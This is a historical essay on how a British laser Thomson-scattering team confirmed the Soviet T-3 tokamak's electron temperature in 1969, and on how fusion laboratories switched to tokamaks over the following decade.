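When light passes over a free electron, its electric field shakes the electron back and forth, and the shaken electron radiates light of its own in nearly every direction. The effect takes its name from J. J. Thomson, whose son George was among the pioneers of fusion research. An electron at rest radiates at the wavelength of the incoming light. A moving electron changes the wavelength twice through the Doppler effect. If it is heading towards the lamp, it meets the wave crests more often, and if it is also heading towards the detector, its own crests arrive closer together. The shift in wavelength is

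Δλ = 2λ sin(θ/2) × v/c

where λ is the original wavelength, θ the angle through which the light turns and c the speed of light. The speed v is the electron's speed in one particular direction, halfway between the line to the lamp and the line to the detector. Motion at right angles to that direction has practically no effect.

In a plasma with a single temperature, the electrons' speeds in any one direction follow a bell curve (a Gaussian), whose width grows as the square root of the temperature. Light that starts with one exact wavelength therefore comes out spread over a bell curve too. Its half-width, measured from the centre to the point where the brightness has dropped to 1/e (37 per cent) of its peak, is

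Δλₑ = 2λ sin(θ/2) × √(2T/mc²)

where mc² is the electron's rest energy, 511 keV. A ruby laser emits red light at 694.3 nanometres. For a detector looking at right angles to the beam, 2 sin(θ/2) is 1.41. At 1 keV the square root is 0.063, which means that a typical electron moves at about 6 per cent of the speed of light. Multiplying the three numbers gives a half-width of about 61 nanometres. At 100 eV it is only 19. Because the temperature varies as the square of the width, a 10 per cent error in the width becomes a 20 per cent error in the temperature.

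Hughes (1962), in *A New Method for the Determination of Plasma Electron Temperature and Density*, proposed making these measurements with a laser, using Thomson scattering, the scattering of light by free electrons. Nobody had yet observed it in a laboratory plasma, because electrons scatter very little light and no source before the laser was both bright enough and close enough to a single wavelength.

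Hughes also pointed out that the total amount of scattered light gives the density, since twice as many electrons scatter twice as much light. Density is harder to measure because the experimenter must know what fraction of the scattered light the apparatus catches. A common way to find out is to fill the empty chamber with a gas of known density and record the light its molecules scatter. The temperature measurement needs no such calibration because it depends only on the shape of the spectrum, which doesn't change if a dirty window dims every wavelength equally.

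The ions scatter almost no laser light directly, because scattering falls as the square of a particle's mass. A proton scatters about 3.4 million times less light than an electron. In a dense plasma, ions can still affect the result indirectly, because electrons crowd around them and scatter as a group. But in T-3 the distance over which electrons rearrange themselves around a charge was about 0.04 millimetres, some fifty times the laser's wavelength, so each electron scattered light independently.

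### What fast electrons would have looked like

The shape of the spectrum mattered for Gottlieb's objection that a few runaway electrons had produced the Soviet diamagnetic signal. A diamagnetic coil might give the same reading for a plasma at 500 eV throughout as for one with 99 per cent of its electrons at 100 eV and 1 per cent at 40 keV. A spectrometer can tell the two apart because each electron contributes the same amount of light, whatever its energy. The electrons at 40 keV would hold 80 per cent of the heat but supply only 1 per cent of the light, and that light would be spread over hundreds of nanometres, so very little of it would fall in any one band.

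| Electrons in the plasma | Half-width of the spectrum | Brightness 61 nm from the laser line, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| All at 100 eV | 19 nm | 0.005% |
| All at 500 eV | 43 nm | 14% |
| All at 1 keV | 61 nm | 37% |
| 99% at 100 eV, 1% at 40 keV | 19 nm, with a faint wide skirt | about 0.05% |

Two plasmas that a diamagnetic coil might not distinguish thus differ in brightness by a factor of more than 200 at a single well-chosen wavelength. Measurements at several wavelengths also show whether the plasma has a single temperature. On a plot of the logarithm of the brightness against the square of the wavelength shift, a plasma with one temperature gives a straight line whose slope gives the temperature, and a mixture of temperatures gives a line with a kink.

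The method would not detect a very small number of runaway electrons, since their light would be lost in the noise. This hardly mattered for T-3, because the dispute was over whether the other electrons, which produce nearly all the light, were hot.

### Very little light

The team eventually used a ruby laser with 3-joule pulses, each containing about 10¹⁹ photons. At T-3's density, around 2 × 10¹⁹ electrons per cubic metre, only about one photon in 75 billion scatters in each centimetre of the beam. Each centimetre therefore scatters about 140 million photons per pulse, in every direction. A lens covering a hundredth of a steradian would collect about 170,000 of them. The spectrometer would lose most of these, and light detectors of the 1960s detected only a few percent of red photons.

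If one in 200 collected photons is detected, the experimenter gets about 800 counts, or about 100 in each of, say, eight wavelength bands. The random scatter in 100 counts is about 10, so the signal in each band is about ten times the noise. The figures for the lens, the losses and the number of bands are round guesses, but the light would be scarce with any reasonable choice.

Stray laser light was the obvious danger, because the lens in this example collects only about one photon for every 60 trillion in the pulse. If the same fraction of the beam bounced off a window or the chamber wall into the lens, it would equal the signal. But stray light keeps the laser's original wavelength, so a good spectrometer can reject it and measure only the wings of the spectrum, where the light must have come from moving electrons.

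To reduce stray laser light further, experimenters use a collimator, a set of narrow openings that keeps the edges of the beam off the walls. They also put something very dark opposite the lens. *Electron Temperature Measurement by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak NOVA II* (Masamune, Yokoyama and colleagues, 1982) describes one made from an array of blue-glass knife edges, which absorb red light and have almost no surface to reflect it.

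### The Culham team

Culham had started work on laser scattering early. *List of Refereed Papers by Dr Michael J. Forrest* records work on ruby-laser pulses published in 1963 and the observation of their light scattering from a plasma in 1964. Derek Robinson, who had written his doctoral thesis on turbulence in ZETA, then used the method on that machine with two colleagues. According to Connor and Windsor's *Derek Robinson* (2011), this was the first use of laser scattering on a ring-shaped plasma. It gave an electron temperature of 172 eV, or about 2 million kelvin, which agreed with an earlier microwave measurement.

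Artsimovich invited Sebastian "Bas" Pease, the director of Culham, to send a British team to the Kurchatov Institute to check T-3 with its own equipment. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* places the offer after the 1968 conference, as a response to the disbelief there, but Connor and Windsor date it to 1967 and say that a meeting at Novosibirsk agreed to take it up. If they are right, Artsimovich asked for the check a year before he made the claim that most needed it, which suggests that he was confident of the result.

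Robinson arrived first, in October 1968, about six weeks after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. He came under an existing exchange agreement between the two laboratories. British security rules required a "reliable person" to accompany him, and his wife Marion, whom he had married in March, did so. He worked on the Soviet tokamaks by day and on the theory of plasma stability in the evenings, so he knew the machine and its staff before the equipment came.

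By December the British had chosen the rest of the team. Nicol Peacock, a specialist in spectroscopy, led it. Peter Wilcock brought technical ingenuity, Mike Forrest had several years of experience with laser scattering, and Harry Jones came as technician. In the spring of 1969 they set up at the Kurchatov Institute with five tonnes of equipment. Volodya Sannikov, a Soviet physicist, worked with them throughout and co-authored the results. In exchange, Valery Chuyanov went to Culham.

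T-3 had no openings suited to a laser, so the Soviet group let the visitors open the ring and fit windows and a collimator. The team put the laser in the basement. Forrest recalls in ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War* that the flywheel generators powering T-3 shook the basement floor, because the sand beneath the concrete had sunk and left it free to vibrate. The generators had earlier hidden the diamagnetic signal, and now their vibration threatened to knock the laser beam out of line, so the team mounted its optics on vibration-proof benches. The hosts grew impatient, and Forrest remembers that nerves "were getting frayed."

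### The pulse that was too long

The team had planned to run the ruby laser in its ordinary mode, in which it emits light for as long as its lamps excite the ruby. Connor and Windsor describe a pulse of 30 joules lasting 30 milliseconds. This mode seemed sensible because sending in more photons produces more scattered light. The laser worked well when T-3 was empty, but the team detected no scattered light when the machine contained a plasma.

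The plasma's own light had hidden the scattered laser light. Impurities in a plasma emit light at many wavelengths, and T-3's plasma glowed much more brightly than the team had expected. The detector stayed open for 30 milliseconds and collected that glow the whole time.

The equipment included a Q-switch as a fallback. This fast optical shutter inside the laser holds the light back while the ruby stores energy, then releases it all at once. The pulses now carried only 3 joules, a tenth as much energy, but lasted 20 to 30 nanoseconds. The laser's power rose from about a thousand watts to more than a hundred million, and during each pulse the scattered light was about 100,000 times stronger relative to the plasma's glow than before.

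Connor and Windsor give the final signal-to-noise ratio as about 10. Random noise from a steady glow grows as the square root of the light collected, so a detector open for a millionth of the time picks up a thousandth of that noise. The signal fell only tenfold. If the glow caused most of the noise in both cases, the ratio improved a hundredfold. It had therefore been about 0.1 with the long pulse, too low to fix by averaging a few more discharges.

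The rest of the team had briefly returned to Britain, so Robinson installed the switch himself. He was ill with what doctors thought was a stomach ulcer. The British embassy's doctor had advised him to go home, but he had refused because leaving would have put the project at risk. The new pulses were then so intense that the quartz prism steering the beam into the plasma absorbed several photons at once, and bubbles formed inside it and blocked the beam. Once that was fixed, Robinson and his Soviet colleagues recorded scattered light from the plasma.

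Connor and Windsor date this first signal to early July. Forrest puts the breakthrough on 22 July, citing an entry in Robinson's notebook ("Indicates Te=1 K eV") and a Polaroid photograph. Perhaps the first faint signal came early in the month and the convincing one later. Peacock flew back at once, and by 6 August the team had 88 results.

### What the laser measured

*Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* appeared in *Nature* in November 1969. Robinson had presented the results at a meeting in Dubna that September, and the journal then held its centenary issue for the paper. It gives electron temperatures from 100 eV to 1 keV and densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹³ electrons per cubic centimetre. The published spectrum fits a Gaussian, as expected if most of the electrons share one temperature. Gottlieb's mixture of cold electrons and a few runaways would have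 given a much narrower curve. According to ITER, most of the measured temperatures were around 10 million degrees, as Artsimovich had announced at Novosibirsk.

The team claimed agreement with the Soviet methods only "where direct comparison has been possible". Direct comparison was difficult because the diamagnetic coil gave an average over the plasma's whole cross-section, while the laser gave the temperature at one point. Relating the two required knowing how the plasma varied across its cross-section, so the team moved the laser's measuring point across it.

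Much later work by Masamune and colleagues on another tokamak shows how far the central temperature can exceed the average. They found that the density fell from the centre to the edge roughly as a parabola and that the temperature fell more steeply, as the square of a parabola. With these profiles, the density-weighted average temperature is exactly half the central value. If T-3's plasma had similar profiles, a laser reading of 1 keV at the centre would correspond to a diamagnetic average of about 500 eV. That is in the middle of the 400 to 600 eV range that Artsimovich's group had reported in 1965, so the two results would agree.

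The British and Soviet measurements disagreed only on density. Connor and Windsor report that the laser gave values 50 per cent higher than the Soviet microwave measurement. The diamagnetic method calculates temperature by dividing the plasma's pressure by its density, so a density 50 per cent higher would lower the temperature by a third. But a microwave beam measures the average density along its path, whereas the laser measures the density at a point. If the density falls off parabolically from the centre, the central value is exactly one and a half times the average along a line through the centre. Part or all of the difference may therefore come from comparing a central density with an average.

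Some who were close to the events remember a better result than the *Nature* paper reports. Chuyanov (2009), in *History of Fusion*, recalls that the reality was "almost twice better" than the Novosibirsk announcement, and Briscoe (2004), in *Derek Charles Robinson*, also writes that T-3's performance exceeded the claims. The *Nature* paper, written at the time by the people who took the measurements, reports only agreement, and it deserves more weight than a recollection forty years later by a man who was in Culham that summer. Chuyanov's memory could still have a basis in fact, because Kadomtsev had told Soviet readers after Novosibirsk that the tokamak's temperature was 0.3 to 0.5 keV, and 1 keV is at least twice that. But Artsimovich's own figure at the conference was nearly 1 keV, and the laser result was not close to double that. T-3 did reach 1.5 keV, but only in its last run, in December,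 after the paper had come out.

The laser result also showed that the diamagnetic method was the more reliable of the two Soviet methods. The conductivity method had given a temperature three or four times lower, so the resistance of T-3's plasma must have been five to eight times that of clean hydrogen at the same temperature. The laser could not show whether impurities or waves caused the extra resistance, and the wave explanation still worried people who wanted to know how a larger machine would behave.

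### Ions, confinement and the triple product

The British apparatus measured the temperature of the electrons but could not measure that of the ions, which are the particles that fuse. The ion temperature still came from Soviet instruments, chiefly the Leningrad analysers of escaping atoms. Petrov, in *Leningrad Fiztekh Fellows in the tokamak team of Lev Andreevich Artsimovich*, describes how a small group brought these analysers to Moscow in the early 1960s, and says their readings helped to confirm that the neutrons T-3 produced in 1969 came from fusion.

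The electrons in T-3 heated the ions, but the ion temperature depended only weakly on the electron temperature. The heat passing from electrons to ions is proportional to (Tₑ − Tᵢ)/Tₑ^(3/2), because hotter electrons have more heat to give but collide less often. For a given ion temperature, this heat flow peaks when the electrons are three times as hot as the ions, and it changes by less than a tenth as the ratio goes from two to five. The ratio in T-3 was about 3.5. Electrons at 600 eV would therefore have heated 300 eV ions nearly as well as electrons at 1 keV did, so the ion temperature reported in 1968 had never been good evidence for the higher electron temperature.

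Artsimovich turned this to advantage in 1970. By Petrov's account, he treated the heat flowing into the ions as independent of the electron temperature, assumed that the ions lost it only through collisions, and obtained a formula for their temperature:

Tᵢ ∝ (I H n R²)^(1/3) / √A

Here I is the plasma current, H the main field, n the density, R the radius of the ring and A the mass of the ion (1 for hydrogen, 2 for deuterium). Petrov collected the measured ion temperatures, and they fitted the formula. This was reassuring about T-3's ions, because the formula does not include turbulence. It also meant that doubling the current would raise the ion temperature by only about a quarter.

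The energy confinement time also depended on electrical measurements and the ion analysers, because the laser supplied only the electrons' share of the stored heat. For T-3's discharges at 85,000 amperes and 2.5 tesla, Wurzel and Hsu list central temperatures of 1.05 keV for electrons and 0.3 keV for ions, a central density of 2.25 × 10¹⁹ per cubic metre and a confinement time of 3 milliseconds. With the profiles that Masamune and colleagues found and the plasma's radius of 15 centimetres, the stored heat comes to about 800 joules. Losing that much in 3 milliseconds takes about 270 kilowatts, which the current could supply if the voltage around the ring was a little over 3 volts. The electrons, though, held over three-quarters of the heat, and it was their temperature that outsiders had doubted.

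Muraoka (2006), in *Laser Thomson scattering diagnostics*, calls the confirmation of T-3's good confinement the technique's most important contribution to fusion. The laser directly confirmed only the temperature, and inferring good confinement from it also required accepting the Soviet figures for power. That inference was easy, however, because the laser ruled out a plasma three times colder, and with it the possibility that T-3 confined plasma only about as well as Bohm's law allows.

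Multiplying the central density, the ion temperature and the confinement time gives T-3's triple product:

2.25 × 10¹⁹ × 0.3 × 0.003 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ keV·s/m³

This triple product is about 200 times Model C's. The well-known 1 keV is the electron temperature, not the ion temperature the calculation needs, and using it would make the result three and a half times as large. Even the smaller figure may be too high, because Wurzel and Hsu infer the number of ions from the number of electrons. An oxygen ion carrying eight charges accounts for eight electrons but provides no fuel. If oxygen alone had given T-3 an effective ion charge of 5, the average in Woods's survey of early tokamaks, the plasma would have had only about 43 per cent as many hydrogen ions as electrons, and the triple product would be less than half as large.

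T-3 was still very far from a reactor, although heating a plasma in a ring no longer looked self-defeating. Ignition is easiest at 14 keV, and even there it needs a triple product (density times temperature times confinement time) about 145,000 times larger than T-3's. T-3's ions were nearly 50 times too cold, and its density multiplied by its confinement time was some 3,000 times too small.

### Why physicists believed it

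The people who checked T-3 had no obvious reason to want it to succeed. Britain had put its effort into pinches, and Robinson had built his career on one. Culham's staff belonged to the Atomic Energy Authority, which had announced ZETA's false temperature in 1958, so they had more reason than most to be careful about claims of a hot plasma in a ring. As ITER notes, T-3 was a spectacular place to show what their laser could do, but a convincing measurement of a cold plasma would have shown that almost as well.

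The check was not fully independent. Soviet staff ran T-3, a Soviet physicist co-authored the paper, and Robinson had worked alongside the group for months. All 88 results also came from the machine that had produced the original claim, so the laser would have shown the same 1 keV even if some accident of construction had made T-3 better than any copy. *Measurement of the electron temperature and density distributions in the plasma* reports that laser scattering later gave temperatures of up to 1.2 keV on the smaller Soviet tokamak, TM-3, which shows that T-3 was at least not the only machine that could get this hot.

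Critics had questioned the Soviet instruments, but nobody had claimed that T-3 itself was unusual. The British brought their own instruments from Culham, which had tested the laser method against microwave measurements on a different plasma. The laser method also had different weaknesses from the Soviet methods. Runaway electrons, generator noise or an error in the density could distort the diamagnetic coil's result, but none of these would change the width of the laser spectrum by the amount needed to match it. If Culham had instead sent a committee to inspect the Soviet coils and recordings, its members would probably have returned with the same disagreement about what the signal meant.

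The result was also easy for other physicists to judge. They could work out the temperature from the width of the bell curve in the published spectrum, using a formula that nobody disputed, without knowing how the Soviet group had filtered its signals or corrected for the plasma's current. Any laboratory with a good ruby laser could repeat the measurement on its own plasma without disturbing it. Culver and Murakami's *Optical Coupling of a Thomson Scattering Laser Te Measurement* describes a system that Oak Ridge built for its tokamak, ORMAK, which fired four 30-nanosecond ruby pulses in each discharge and could measure temperatures from 50 eV to 2 keV.

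## How laboratories switched to tokamaks, 1969 to 1979

The Culham team's laser measurement in Moscow ended the argument over T-3's temperature, but it does not fully explain why other laboratories switched to tokamaks. Five American laboratories were already asking to build tokamaks or something close to them before the team had seen any scattered light.

### From Artsimovich's visit to Dubna

Artsimovich spent a month in the United States in the spring of 1969, with an office at MIT, and promoted the tokamak with reservations. He told the Los Alamos physicists that their own next machine, a theta pinch called Scyllac, was the most promising line in the American programme. He ranked the tokamak first only for the Soviet Union, where he did not yet have the money for his next large one. He also said that the plasma's own current could not heat a tokamak beyond several keV, so it would need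 another heating method, perhaps radio waves or beams of fast neutral atoms.

Artsimovich brought measurements, including an ion temperature measured in two ways, and an attitude that suited experimenters. Tuck records his view that letting theorists dictate experimental policy had been disastrous for some laboratories. Artsimovich said experimenters should build machines that push the plasma as far into the unknown as possible and let the theorists work on whatever they observed. A laboratory that followed this advice could build a tokamak without first knowing why it worked.

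Physics Today's *US Fusion Experimenters Want to Try Tokomaks Now*, published on 1 July 1969, reported that the visit had set off "a wave of US proposals". It named Princeton, Oak Ridge, MIT, the University of Texas and the San Diego company Gulf General Atomic. Monthly magazines go to press some time before publication, so the laboratories had probably made these proposals by early June.

| Date | Event |
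|---|---|
| Spring 1969 | Artsimovich visits the United States |
| 1 July | *Physics Today* reports tokamak proposals from five laboratories |
| July | The Culham team detects scattered light from T-3 |
| 6 August | The team has 88 results |
| About 1 September | Princeton proposes converting Model C (counting back from its completion) |
| September | The team reports its results at Dubna |
| November | *Nature* publishes them |
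| Between November and January 1970 | Princeton starts rebuilding Model C |
| 1 May 1970 | Princeton's tokamak starts running |

The American physicists therefore acted on Soviet measurements that Spitzer and Gottlieb had distrusted only months before. The risk was limited, because a proposal committed them to little and building a tokamak was another way of checking T-3. Unlike the laser measurements, it would show whether a second machine behaved like the first. Some laboratories also had little to lose. Oak Ridge's main machine, DCX, was a mirror-type trap, and in 1967 Ohkawa and Rostoker had listed it among the experiments in which an instability seemed to have affected confinement.

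At Dubna in September, Peacock, Robinson and Sannikov reported an electron temperature of 900 ± 100 eV. Physics Today's *Cold Octopole and Hot Tokomak Show Long Confinement Times* (1969) gave this figure alongside the 1,000 eV that the Kurchatov group had measured earlier. The article also gave a confinement time of about 25 milliseconds, which was probably again the time the plasma stayed hot, not the energy confinement time.

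Meade (2009), in *50 Years of Fusion Research*, told a Princeton audience that the Dubna result turned sceptics into advocates overnight, and that the telephone lines to Princeton were busy with instructions to modify Model C. He was speaking forty years later, and "overnight" cannot be right for people who had already proposed tokamaks in June, though the decision to modify Model C may well have been that sudden.

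### Princeton gives up Model C

Princeton had more to lose from switching than the other four laboratories, because it had invented the stellarator and its largest machine since the early 1960s had been the Model C stellarator. Harold Furth, who had moved from Livermore in 1967 to help run Princeton's experiments, did the most to end its commitment to the stellarator.

Furth already had a theoretical reason to look beyond stellarators. In 1965 and 1966 he had worked at a workshop in Trieste with two Soviet theorists, Roald Sagdeev and Alex Galeev, on how particles wander in twisted ring-shaped fields. Some particles get caught in the weaker field on the outside of the ring and bounce back and forth as in a mirror machine. If the ring is the same all the way around (axisymmetric), the path of such a particle, projected onto a cross-section of the tube, is banana-shaped. Collisions then move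 the particle outward in steps about as wide as the banana, so particles leak out much faster than in the simplest theory. A stellarator's field also varies along the ring, which lets some particles stray much further, on paths Furth called super-bananas.

Soon after he arrived at Princeton, Furth led a review of what the laboratory should build next. According to *Harold Furth*, a memorial booklet, the plan was for a series of experiments in fairly simple axisymmetric rings. The laboratory went on to build two, the Spherator and FM-1, each with a metal ring inside the plasma to carry part of the current. Before Princeton had any reason to believe T-3's temperature, the reviewers also recognised the tokamak as a machine of the same class, though hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union was working on it.

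An often-repeated story makes Furth look less far-sighted. In it, Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) officials want Model C converted to test the Soviet claims, and Furth refuses to consider it. Then Oak Ridge announces that it will build a tokamak, Gottlieb takes Furth to lunch, and the two come back explaining how to convert Model C. Both accounts could be true, since someone could like a class of machine and still think a particular claim about it is wrong. If Furth did refuse, he had probably stopped refusing by June, when Princeton was on the magazine's list. Rivalry with Oak Ridge would also explain why Princeton did not wait the one or two years that Artsimovich had recommended.

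Accounts of how long the conversion took range from four to eight months. Hammett (2024), in *Lyman Spitzer's Legacy of Innovation in the Quest for Fusion Energy*, gives four, Fusion Energy Base's *ST* gives five, and Meade and the Furth booklet give six. Eight comes from the title of a 1971 engineering paper about the machine, "from Proposal to Plasma in 8 Months". The eight months evidently include planning, and the shorter periods probably start when workers began taking Model C apart.

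Princeton had wanted to try a tokamak since the spring, but these durations imply that it did not break up its stellarator until the British had confirmed T-3's temperature. The new machine, the Symmetric Tokamak (ST), started on 1 May 1970. Eight months earlier was the beginning of September 1969, when the Culham team had its results and was about to present them. Six, five or four months earlier was November, December or January, all after the Dubna meeting.

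Artsimovich's visit started the American switch to tokamaks, and the laser measurement secured its most expensive part, Princeton's decision to give up Model C. If the laser had shown 300 eV at T-3's centre, Oak Ridge or MIT might still have built a small tokamak out of curiosity, but Princeton probably would not have given up Model C. The *Nature* paper of November came too late to have much effect on these decisions, because everyone making them had already heard the result at Dubna or from someone who had been there.

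Princeton reused Model C's coils and power supplies in the ST where it could, but the ST needed a new vacuum vessel, because Model C was a racetrack with straight sides and a tokamak has to be circular. The coils were meant to give between 3.5 and 4.5 tesla, compared with Model C's usual 3.5. The electrons reached 2.2 keV, more than twice the temperature in T-3, and according to the Furth booklet, Princeton had confirmed the Soviet results within six months of starting up. Evidence for good confinement now came from Princeton as well as Moscow, and the Princeton researchers had until recently been defending the stellarator, the tokamak's rival.

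Princeton ran the ST until 1974, and during that time Furth proposed two successors. The Adiabatic Toroidal Compressor (ATC) would squeeze the plasma with a rising magnetic field to heat it further, and the much larger Princeton Large Torus would test how confinement changed with size.

### Who decided in Washington

The AEC paid for nearly all of this, but it mostly approved or refused the laboratories' proposals. In 1972 the GAO, Congress's auditors, examined how the AEC ran its fusion programme. Until that August, the headquarters office had a director and five professional staff. A Standing Committee of outside advisers and temporary technical panels reviewed proposals, and laboratories needed AEC approval for any device costing more than $500,000.

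The auditors found that laboratories did not always wait for this approval. One had built a modified version of a device that the AEC had turned down. Another had not submitted its proposal because its first estimate was under $500,000. Laboratories had also begun spending on two devices before the AEC approved them, and the GAO discusses ATC under that heading. The AEC accepted the GAO's recommendation to tighten the rule.

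This makes it hard to put a date on an American decision to switch. The AEC probably approved the ST between the July proposals and the end of 1969, when the work was under way, but the laboratories were leading. The budget does not show a switch either. The GAO's figures for the AEC's operating funds, in millions of dollars, are these:

| Recipient | Fiscal year 1969 | Fiscal year 1972 |
|---|---|---|
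| Livermore | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Princeton | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Oak Ridge | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Los Alamos | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Universities and other institutions | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Total | 26.5 | 31.0 |

Fiscal year 1969 ended in June, just as the tokamak proposals were coming in. Three years later Princeton's funding was 8 per cent higher, an increase that inflation would have cancelled out. Funding at Los Alamos, which stayed with theta pinches, had grown by nearly half. The largest proportional increase therefore went to theta pinches, which Artsimovich had recommended to the Americans, and the laboratories that switched early to tokamaks did so with about the same money they had previously spent on other work.

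The official commitments came later and grew. In June 1971 President Nixon told Congress he had asked for an extra $2 million for fusion because recent progress suggested that scientists might show it to be feasible within the decade. In November the AEC said its programme was entering a "scientific feasibility" phase, and in December it gave fusion its own division. According to a Caltech magazine article, Roy Gould, a Caltech physicist who ran the AEC's fusion work at about this time, attributed the new optimism to T-3 and to the good results that followed at four American laboratories. In February 1973 Physics Today reported that the Princeton Large Torus had received a very high priority and that the AEC hoped to speed up its construction.

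The most consequential decision came in July 1974, when the committee that had replaced the Standing Committee met for three days in Washington and voted to go ahead with the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, a machine meant to burn real fusion fuel. The committee's members were Robert Hirsch, the head of the AEC's fusion division, his three assistant directors and the fusion directors of Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Princeton. Physics Today (1974) reported that the audience heartily endorsed the decision, including former sceptics. Among them were Gottlieb, who had told Artsimovich at Novosibirsk that his result was impossible, and Kenneth Fowler, who ran the mirror programme at Livermore and had his own machines to protect.

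By then the oil embargo of 1973 had greatly increased fusion funding. Meade says the American fusion budget rose fifteenfold in ten years. Because the total was growing so fast, Livermore and Los Alamos could agree to a large tokamak and keep their own programmes. They would have had strong reason to oppose it if the AEC had had to pay for it out of the 1972 budget.

### The first tokamaks outside the Soviet Union

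The world had nine tokamaks in 1968, all of them Soviet, according to Murakami and Eubank's *Recent progress in tokamak experiments*. By May 1979, when they wrote, there were more than a hundred, in the Soviet Union, the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere. The number had doubled about every three years. The table lists some of the first tokamaks outside the Soviet Union, with a date by which each was running.

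| Machine | Laboratory | Running by |
|---|---|---|
| ST | Princeton | May 1970 |
| Ormak | Oak Ridge | 1971 |
| ATC | Princeton | 1972 |
| JFT-2 | Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute | 1972 |
| TFR | Fontenay-aux-Roses, France | March 1973 |
| Pulsator | Garching, West Germany | 1973 |
| Alcator | MIT | 1973 |
| Doublet II | Gulf General Atomic, San Diego | 1973 |
| DITE | Culham, Britain | 1975 |

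The French machine, TFR, was the most ambitious of the early copies. In 1970 France decided to bring its fusion research together at Fontenay-aux-Roses, outside Paris, and a team under Paul-Henri Rebut started planning a tokamak at once. TFR was almost exactly as big around as T-3, but its plasma was 20 centimetres in radius instead of 15. Its much larger power supplies could drive a current of 400,000 amperes. It cost 15 million francs, and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, paid almost half. Three months after TFR's first plasma, a beam of fast electrons burned a hole in the inside wall of the chamber. Gottlieb was right that tokamaks can produce such runaway electrons, though he had been wrong about them in T-3.

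Britain, which had checked the T-3 result, was slower than France or Japan to build a large tokamak. Culham first ran CLEO, a ring it had designed as a stellarator, as a tokamak, and then built DITE. The University of Texas had been on the 1969 list, but its Texas Experimental Tokamak, which was meant to be open to visiting teams, was still about to start in the spring of 1980, according to Physics Today.

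The count of a hundred slightly overstates the tokamak's importance, since it gives a small university machine the same weight as the Princeton Large Torus. The machines also differed a good deal, because most laboratories changed something when they copied T-3. MIT used an unusually strong magnetic field, and Princeton's ATC compressed its plasma. Japan's DIVA and Britain's DITE diverted the outermost field lines away from the plasma to carry off impurities. Oak Ridge was already planning a successor to Ormak in October 1973, and an internal report from the laboratory includes a phase in which the new machine would burn deuterium and tritium. In January 1974 Europhysics News reported that research centres "all over the world" were studying the tokamak, and that people confidently expected a demonstration of scientific feasibility in the early eighties.

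### Why copying was quick

The early tokamaks were small. Meade gives their typical plasma volume as about one cubic metre, compared with 35 to 100 cubic metres for the large machines of the late 1970s. The large machines took about six years to build, whereas the ST took about six months. A group could propose a small tokamak, build it and publish results before its funders lost interest, and could have recovered if the machine failed.

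A laboratory with a stellarator already had much of the equipment for a tokamak, including the plain ring-shaped main coils that go around the tube, generators to power them and vacuum pumps. Stellarators tolerate errors much less well than tokamaks. Ohkawa and Rostoker noted in 1967 that the good results from the Garching stellarator were very sensitive to small errors in the field and to the exact position of the plate that produced the plasma.

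Laboratories also did not have to invent a way to heat the plasma, since ohmic heating takes it to about 1 keV without beams or radio transmitters. Murakami and Eubank call this the simplest and most efficient way to make a relatively hot and dense plasma. Groups that had worked on stellarators and pinches already knew how to do it, because they had been driving currents through plasmas for years.

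The limit on heating that Artsimovich had pointed out in 1969 still applied. A hotter plasma resists less, so the same current heats it about 32 times less at 10 keV than at 1 keV. Tokamak plasmas were therefore easy to heat at first but became harder to heat as their temperature rose. By October 1973 Princeton had tried a low-power beam of neutral atoms on ATC. Physics Today reported that the ions gained 20 to 25 per cent in energy, as theory predicted, and that no harmful instability appeared.

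Tokamaks were small and quick to build, but so were mirror machines and pinches, which laboratories had been copying for ten years. These advantages would not have been enough to make laboratories switch without the high temperature measured in T-3.

### What the tokamak displaced

Tihiro Ohkawa of Gulf General Atomic also caused a sensation at the Dubna meeting, with his octopole. It was one of the multipoles, which had been the main American hope for a ring-shaped machine without Bohm diffusion. He and Donald Kerst had started the work in 1961, and Kerst set up a parallel programme at the University of Wisconsin the next year.

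In a toroidal octopole, four metal rings run the long way around inside the plasma and carry currents in the same direction, while the outer wall carries the return current. The combined magnetic field grows stronger outward on average, which is as close as a toroidal device can come to Ioffe's reshaped mirror field. In the first version, which Ohkawa and Rostoker described in 1967, the plasma's electric fluctuations were several orders of magnitude smaller than in stellarators. The plasma lasted only about ten Bohm times, apparently because particles hit the rods that held up the rings. Adding more rods shortened its lifetime, and losses to the rods could account for the measured lifetimes to within a factor of two.

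Ohkawa built a bigger octopole, with a plasma volume of 10,000 litres and supports designed to reduce losses. At a density of 10¹¹ particles per cubic centimetre and a temperature of a few eV, the plasma's decay time was 200 milliseconds, or about 300 Bohm times. For the first 150 milliseconds, the plasma leaked at the rate expected from collisions alone, which nobody had achieved in T-3. The losses then gradually came to resemble Bohm diffusion.

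By the yardstick that had governed the arguments of the 1960s, the octopole won easily. Ohkawa's 300 Bohm times were at least ten times T-3's figure and already within the range that Lubkin had given for a reactor. The triple product ranks them the other way. Take 3 eV for "a few", assume the ions were as hot as the electrons and let the decay time stand in for the energy confinement time. The octopole's triple product is then

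10¹⁷ × 0.003 × 0.2 = 6 × 10¹³ keV·s/m³

or about 300 times less than T-3's, and a little less even than Model C's. Density multiplied by time was only three times lower than in T-3. The rest of the gap was temperature, 3 eV against 300.

Ohkawa and Rostoker wrote in 1967 that a kilovolt plasma would need stronger fields, a larger volume or both, and that the cost would probably keep the next generation of experiments from seriously attempting it. Within about a year, T-3 had electrons at a kilovolt. Physicists who had to choose in late 1969 chose the hot plasma over one they understood.

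The octopole's second handicap was its metal rings. Physics Today judged in December 1969 that they made it unlikely that anyone could scale the machine up into a reactor. The rings would sit in the middle of the burning fuel, under constant bombardment by neutrons. They would also need either supporting rods, which soaked up plasma, or magnets to float them, which had to stay extremely cold. The magazine suggested learning why the octopole confined plasma well and applying the lesson to a more suitable shape. Ohkawa's group did something like this with its next machines, the Doublets, which replaced the rings with current in the plasma itself. This made them tokamaks with a plasma shaped like an hourglass. Princeton's Spherator gave similarly good confinement soon after the octopole, and in 1972 the AEC still listed both among its achievements, next to the ST.

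Stellarator research declined the most. Hammett says physicists mostly abandoned stellarators for tokamaks in 1969, and the largest stellarator in the West had become a tokamak by spring 1970. Garching and several Japanese universities continued stellarator research on a smaller scale.

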